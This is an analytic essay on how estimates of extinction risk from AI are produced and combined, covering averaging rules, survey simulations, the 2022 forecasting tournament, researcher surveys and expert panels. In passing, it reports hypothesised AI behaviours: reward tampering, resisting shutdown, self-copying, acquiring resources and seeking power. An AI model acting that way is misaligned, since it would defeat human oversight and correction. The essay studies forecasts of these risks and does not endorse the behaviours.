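√(0.01 × 0.5) = 7.1%

Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The odds here are 1/99 and 1, and their geometric mean is √(1/99), or about 0.1005. Converting this back into a probability gives 0.1005/1.1005, or 9.1%.

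The rules differ even more if the first person is more confident:

| Rule | 1% and 50% | 0.01% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Plain geometric means of the chances of doom and survival may not add up to 100%. For survival chances of 99% and 50%, the mean is 70.4%. For the matching chances of doom, 1% and 50%, it is about 7%, so the total is only 77%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem, and Bates's 1.6% is calculated that way.

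There is a good case for combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. When one forecaster tested several rules on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, slightly better than the arithmetic mean's 0.122. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that geometric averaging can give the same result as properly updating on other people's opinions. Under standard assumptions, arithmetic averaging can do so only in trivial cases.

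The opposing essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives each a third. The essay recommends the arithmetic mean when we think that one of several experts or models is roughly right but can't tell which. It warns that one unreliable person can pull the geometric mean of odds down as far as they like by giving a small enough probability.

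The choice of rule also explains why the estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6%. Bates used the geometric mean of odds for the averages in the survey table, and their product was 18.7%. Arithmetic means would have given 9.7%, because the geometric mean of odds gave more weight to answers close to 100%. Bates then used the geometric mean of odds to average the 5,000 products. The extreme values there are mostly tiny, so the rule lowered the average, to 1.6%.

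### Which average a decision needs

Another reader tested the 1.6% with a bet. We toss a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with both equally likely. We win $80 if both coins land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Our chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so it is 25% overall, and the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance at 9%. At 9%, the bet would lose $11 on average, so anyone who used that figure would turn it down.

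The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as the betting odds it would consider fair. On that definition, the simulation's answer is its arithmetic mean of 9.6%, which is too high even for the 7% threshold, while 1.6% would have been low enough for the top prize. Sandberg and colleagues also used an arithmetic mean. Their exact formula for the chance of an empty galaxy, given in a footnote, averages that chance over all the possible numbers of civilizations. The mean number of civilizations had misled people because they wanted to know whether there were any, but the mean risk from AI is already the probability people want.

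Bates replied that the contest allowed other conceptions of probability, that the best average depends on its use, and that the dispute over averages matters less than the spread. Bates imagined buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning from a builder that any house wired by a certain bad electrician has a 50% risk and every other house 1%. No house in the neighborhood has a 10% risk. Owners should first find out who did their wiring. Then the owner of a dangerous house should sell or rewire it, while the owner of a safe one can skip the expensive insurance.

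This is a strong argument for investigating the premises. In the three-premise example, learning the true probability of one premise would change the risk from 9.4% to either 18.6% or 0.2%. Bates advised funders to study whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, because the answer best separated the low-risk runs from the high-risk ones. But until the house owner finds out about the wiring, a fair insurance premium should reflect a 10% risk. AI developers and governments are in the same position now, and the chance that the true risk is low doesn't reduce the figure they should act on.

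### Disagreement among respondents

The simulation's ranges come from differences between people's answers, which can be much wider or narrower than anyone's uncertainty about the world. If all 42 respondents had given 60% for every premise, every run would have produced 4.7%, even if they were all deeply unsure. One reader described two people who both put doom at 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. The survey would have recorded the same answer from both, even though they disagree about whether there are low-risk and high-risk worlds.

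Bates had not asked respondents for ranges, and some complained that a single number couldn't express their view. According to the essay itself, the result describes what a community believes and is only as good as that community's judgment. The alternative is to question experts formally about their own uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as often costly and slow, and notes that few people know both AI development and the fields in which AI could do harm.

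A few extreme respondents also had a large effect. When a reader suggested leaving out outliers, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each premise, and the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation overlooked in the essay. Someone who gives a very low answer may know something the others don't, or may have misread the question, and we can't tell which from the survey.

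The low typical case also depends on the structure of the argument. In Soares's list, survival requires several things at once. If we reverse the three-premise example in the same way, so that survival requires all three, the risk averages 90.6% and is above 99% in seven of the eight combinations. Bates found only one published model with probabilities for each step, Carlsmith's, and left uncertainty about the structure for another essay.

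### Dependence between the premises

The simulation also assumes that answers to different premises are independent. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six premises and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we mix their answers premise by premise, as the simulation does, the mean falls to 2.6%. Mixing makes sense if each person is right about some premises and wrong about others. But if they disagree about something more basic, such as how controllable AI is, most of the combinations represent views that neither of them holds.

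The premises can also share a cause, as the stages of Trump's campaign did. If the three premises in the small example are either all at 0.9 or all at 0.01, the mean risk is 36.5% instead of 9.4%, and half of the possible worlds are very dangerous.

Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated premises but thought that the main result would survive. The answers were more correlated than chance would explain, though mostly around the alignment premise, and a version that merged some of the premises gave much the same geometric mean of odds. A reader then suggested a more direct check, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers without mixing them. Bates did so, and these are the results next to the earlier ones:

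| How the respondents' answers are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixed across people, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Each person's own product, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mixed across people, arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
| Each person's own product, arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Direct answers, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |

Bates concluded that mixing different people's answers might lower the result by about half, which is small next to uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude, but the effect was large for the contest's question. The arithmetic mean is 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together, slightly above the 15% that the essay argued was too high.

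The second and last rows apply the same rule to answers from the same people but differ by a factor of ten. At least some respondents gave six answers that imply a far lower risk than the one they stated directly. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo also noticed this mismatch in their own figures.

### What to publish with a range

Anyone who derives an extinction probability from ranges should say where each range comes from. "20% to 60%" could be one person's uncertainty, the spread of answers to a survey, or the results of different models, and only the first directly states how unsure someone is. People who run surveys should also publish each respondent's answers, where respondents allow it, so that readers can see how much a few outliers affect the results.

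Anyone deriving the estimate also has to state how the premises vary together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws all the inputs for each run from one expert, which keeps that expert's views together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists more elaborate tools, such as Bayesian networks, which map how one quantity depends on others. If nobody knows how strong the dependence is, the author can at least report two answers, one for independent premises and one for premises that rise and fall together. In the small example, these would be 9.4% and 36.5%.

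Finally, the author should name the averaging rule and give the arithmetic mean alongside any other summary. Readers who see only "1.6%" would think that Bates's respondents were far less worried than the Future Fund. They also need 9.6%, 17.3% and the share of results below 3% to see that the respondents disagreed widely and that many were quite worried.

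## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the attempt to settle its disagreement

Bates's respondents filled in a survey but never had to defend their answers to people who disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock, paid people with opposing views to argue over several months. The 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made their last forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

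The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

### Scoring forecasts of the distant future

Organizers usually score forecasts against what happens, which doesn't work for extinction by 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a March 2022 proposal, says long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims.

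For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. Those whose predictions were closest scored best. If everyone else is trying to find the true probability, the best way to predict their answers is to try to find it too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes an earlier test of reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers, such as COVID vaccinations, commodity prices and the weather. Forecasters scored against the outcomes did better than those who received no score, and reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes. But people forecasting the weather share a lot of good evidence, which brings their guesses together near the truth. People forecasting extinction may share only an idea of what superforecasters tend to say. Suppose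 a participant believes the risk is 20% but expects most superforecasters to answer 1%. Her best strategy is to predict 1%, and a high score would show that she understands superforecasters, whatever the true risk is.

Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This would support the low estimates if the score measured long-range accuracy, but nobody knows whether it does. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so some of their advantage may come from familiarity.

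### The medians and the reasons behind them

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes of extinction together, and the table adds the medians for AI alone. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity. For the AI extinction question, a fall in population to below 5,000 also counted as extinction.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
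|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The most common argument for a low probability of extinction was that it is extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand people elsewhere belong to uncontacted tribes that don't rely on the rest of civilization. Another thought that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than people have to exterminate raccoons. Forecasters with low estimates also expected armies to fight back and governments to regulate AI. Some believed that general AI would need scientific breakthroughs, which are hard to predict.

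Those with higher estimates cited rapid progress and the possibility that AI would improve itself. One team's AI expert argued that a system built to maximize a reward would find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it, and would then have to stop people from switching it off. Another team suggested that people might die as a side effect, for instance if an AI reduced the oxygen in the air to keep metal from corroding. One forecaster noted that people in another tournament had underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most related to safety.

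The argument about remote villagers can explain only a small part of the gap. Dividing the medians suggests that, if AI killed a tenth of humanity, superforecasters would give about an 18% chance of extinction and experts 25%. These figures are rough, because medians don't combine exactly. If superforecasters adopted the experts' 25%, their probability of extinction would rise only from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they kept their 18% but adopted the experts' 12% for catastrophe, it would rise to 2.1%. So the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity.

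Superforecasters also placed more than 90% of this century's risk of extinction from AI after 2050. They put the chance at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050.

A survey after the tournament asked for "the probability of human extinction" by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, but didn't name a cause. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median was 1%, up from 0.225% on the tournament's question about extinction caused by AI. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups' tournament medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%, so the increase may come partly or entirely from asking about a different event rather than from the assumption about artificial general intelligence.

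### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their forecasts much, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people weigh evidence methodically, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

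The second finding suggests that worried participants misjudged how widely others shared their concern. The first is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the end of the century.

The format made persuasion harder too. Participants had dozens of questions to cover, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Others would have preferred video calls to exchanging comments with anonymous usernames. Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought people were underrating AI, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who considered recent advances mostly hype, and was unprepared to explain his view to them.

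### Spread within the groups and the effect of wording

Forecasts differ hugely within each group, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* sorts the nonzero forecasts from lowest to highest. At the fifth percentile, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.21 × 10^−8 from AI and 8.97 × 10^−8 from nuclear war. Over the 78 years to 2100, these come to about one in a million and seven in a million.

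The most optimistic forecasters therefore considered nuclear war a greater threat than AI, although both groups' median estimates were much higher for AI. The superforecasters' medians, for example, were 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war. A reader who sees only the medians would conclude that forecasters agree on which danger is worse.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. It later asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them examples, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for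 extinction from AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

The second survey both changed the format and added examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed. One thought that percentages make people think of numbers from 1 to 99, and another thought that the rare events in the examples had pulled the answers down.

An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to using probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could be thousands of times smaller and still matter. If the percentage format had inflated the experts' 3% tenfold, they would otherwise have given 0.3%, which is below the superforecasters' median.

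In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. A tournament on extinction makes people think about it for months, and neither the probability they would have given before nor the one they give afterwards is obviously right.

### A closer look at the disagreement

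Some critics thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because its participants never properly engaged with each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having a smaller group, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, work together for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

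Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks. On each call they had to summarize the other person's view before looking for the source of the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this more narrowly than most writers do, as either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would not count.

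| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's arguments much as the other side described them itself. Skeptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and concerned participants said that survival requires many things to go right. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed in the same way about which outcome to break into steps. Some participants still felt misunderstood by the other group, and a person can summarize an argument correctly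 without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### Events that could settle it by 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked which observable events would change people's minds. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

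Take someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance overall. She thinks an event is 35% likely and would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen has to be:

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The question is informative for her because either answer would change her estimate and neither is close to certain. The table gives each group's median for several events, with the concerned group first and the skeptics second.

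| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
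| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Technologies capable of causing extinction make progress | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

The question about the evaluators' finding was among the best for bringing the two sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Faster economic growth, which often comes up in arguments about AI, made no difference to the median person on either side.

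The 5% figure understates how much the skeptics would react. If evaluators did report these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be ten times as high. The ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the skeptics' would fall from about 230 to 25. But the two estimates would still be 24 percentage points apart, and the skeptics thought such a report only 1% likely by 2030.

Skeptics also can't expect their estimates to change much. By the reasoning Carlsmith applied to predictable changes of mind, someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. Participants in the study weren't asked how their estimates would change if several surprising events happened together, which might move them much further than any single event.

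Some of the answers look unstable. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, the concerned group put the risk at 37% if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly incidents. When they spent about an hour forecasting a more carefully defined version, they put it at 17%, below their estimate if no such incidents happened. They may have changed their minds about whether disasters would prompt people to act in time, or the new definition may have changed what they pictured. Either way, an event that sounds like evidence of danger can lower the estimated risk.

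One of the most informative questions for each group was whether the people it trusts would change their minds. This is reasonable if only important new evidence would persuade those people, but an outsider can't tell from the question what that evidence would be.

### What remained after eight weeks

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, a premise that people often expect to divide them. Skeptics gave this a 90% chance and concerned participants 88%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups disagreed about how soon AI would then far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

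The two groups disagreed widely about timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. But their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

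Those figures combine a longer deadline with a broader set of events, so they don't show directly which change brings the groups' forecasts closer together. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the groups' medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%. Broadening the event without extending the deadline therefore removes only part of the disagreement, and the longer deadline probably accounts for much of the rest. A skeptic with a p(doom) of 0.12% may expect disaster to be delayed by centuries rather than avoided for good.

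The groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, and wanted to see AI actually do something dangerous. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large mammals, so they wanted a reason to think that people would fare better against a more intelligent competitor. Because they used such different reference classes, the two groups can accept every recent fact about AI and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

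Waiting for demonstrations has the same weakness as demanding past cases of extinction, because the first clear demonstration might also be the catastrophe. Some skeptics accepted that low probabilities don't remove the need to act. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote.

### The first accuracy results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In September of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

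| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad result in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

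Each result favors the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that assumes the results are independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They are good evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

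The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They had forecast faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

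Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which favor such rules.

Participants' accuracy so far on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of extinction, so we can't use it to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Anyone who prefers the lower number because superforecasters gave it is relying on their record from earlier tournaments, which mostly concerns politics and economics over periods of up to two years.

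The mistakes about AI could still matter for the superforecasters' reasoning. The skeptics in the follow-up study already expected very capable AI by 2100, so learning that it will come sooner wouldn't change that premise much. But they also expected humans to remain in charge until 2450. If that date is much too late, some of the 30% probability they spread over a thousand years belongs in this century, and their probability for 2100 should rise. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

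### What a group median adds

On the short-range questions, the participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because individual errors partly cancel. A median also keeps one person's extreme answer from dominating the result and lets readers see whether their own view is unusual.

Combining forecasts doesn't cancel errors that the forecasters share, and these forecasters drew on earlier work. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their team had copied Carlsmith's model and put in their own numbers. Citing Carlsmith's 5% and the tournament's medians as separate support therefore counts some of the same reasoning twice.

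The experts may also have been unrepresentative. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worked on AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. If so, adding more people like them would make their median look more precise but not make it more representative.

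The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median probability of extinction has an upper end only about twice its lower end. This interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar superforecasters, not how uncertain each of them was or how far superforecasters as a group might be from the truth.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens (0.01% for pathogens) add up to about 0.46%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Other dangers may account for the rest, but checking that would require the individual forecasts, as it would with the medians for Carlsmith's premises.

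*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk look reliable, partly because we don't know whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to the distant future. That is a good reason not to treat the medians of 3% and 0.38% as measurements. They are still a useful record of what two groups believed after months of work, and the written arguments show which steps to examine.

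Combining the groups can produce a number that represents neither. At the end of the follow-up study, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The median of all 22 was therefore 2.2%, although half had been recruited because they thought the risk was tiny and half because they thought it was large. Adding a few more people from either side would move the median into that side's range, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

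## Researcher surveys, expert panels and AI forecasters

Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months on their forecasts and wrote down their arguments. Most claims about what "AI experts" think of extinction rest on a survey that takes about 15 minutes. Newer figures come from expert panels and, since September 2026, from AI models. They vary considerably in how much reasoning supports them, and most are not about extinction.

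### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part in its survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports their answers to four questions about very bad outcomes. Three of the questions concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Each respondent got one of these three at random, along with the fourth question.

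| Event | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| AI's long-run effect is "extremely bad," assuming that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 38% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should hold similar views. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to believe. The difference between the groups is also smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift from 47% to 51% in the share answering at least 10% was enough to move the median from 5% to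 10%.

Many people cite a mean instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as the mean for extinction within 100 years, although the question also covered disempowerment. The mean is nearly three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. The mean on the fourth question was only 9%, even though that question assumed very capable AI, had no deadline and allowed for other terrible outcomes, all of which should have made the answer higher. A writer can therefore cite 5%, 9%, 10% or 14.4% from the same survey. The choice of figure hardly matters for some decisions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify large investments in AI safety.

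Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but in every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for two such similar events were 69 years apart.

Critics have worried more about who responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered how much such refusals could change the results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the share giving at least 10% would be only about 20% among all researchers, compared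 with 40% among respondents. Applying the same assumption to everyone who gave at least 5% on the fourth question would cut their share from 58% to about 32% and bring the median below 5%.

Christiano thought such a strong effect was implausible, since the invitation mentioned only AI progress. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey of this kind and that about 95% of those who started it finished. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so people with a special interest in AI risk can't have produced that figure. Selection may even work in the opposite direction, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

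The reply about unreflective respondents is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the 5% probably doesn't reflect much reasoning. AI Impacts calls the answers guesses but argues that they still disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. That seems right, whether the median is 2% or 10%.

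The survey covered some possible premises for an extinction estimate. The median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI research by AI would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and only "take actions to attain power" had a median below an even chance. But respondents did not have to derive their extinction figures from these answers, so we can't tell which step a researcher who said 5% doubted.

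### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 responded, about two thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see future AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think it will have no goals of its own, we can always turn it off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself and may escape control.

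These views concern different premises in Carlsmith's argument. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool doubts that companies will build systems that pursue goals. Someone who trusts the off switch accepts that companies might build them, but expects people to recover from any failure. Both may give a low p(doom), but different evidence would change their minds.

The ratings also show why words are a poor substitute for numbers. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and often hears estimates of 20% could reasonably hold both views.

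Field suspects that skepticism comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation could also arise because worry leads people to read the literature. Field had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about technology, and their views barely changed. This is some evidence against Field's explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

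### A lower threshold for catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected both probabilities and reasons from 272 experts recruited by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Between September and November 2025, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. Between rounds they saw each other's anonymous answers and arguments and could revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

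On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12% when the experts assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, but a catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, which is more than 800 times higher. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to pass the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set this threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some AI risks already cost more than that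 each year.

The University of Queensland (2026) told the public that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. This is accurate, but readers could miss that the estimate covers any one of these outcomes. An expert who gave 10% may have been thinking almost entirely of financial losses, and the published averages don't separate those from the other outcomes.

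Combining the 18 risks would also be a mistake. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, the total could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high total, because they didn't ask for one and the outcomes are probably correlated.

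The experts' written reasons do more to explain why a risk might persist than how large it is. One expert argued that power will stay concentrated because the companies developing AI are best placed to capture its benefits. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the chance of catastrophe from power centralization is 11% even with mitigation, rather than 3%. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly match those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which would allow a stated 10% to be 1%. They also acknowledge that their experts have no forecasting record and rated only risks in their own fields, which experts may worry about more than other people do.

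### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now regularly questions a panel of over 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, together with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One event was a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' medians were:

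| Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| … if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| … if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

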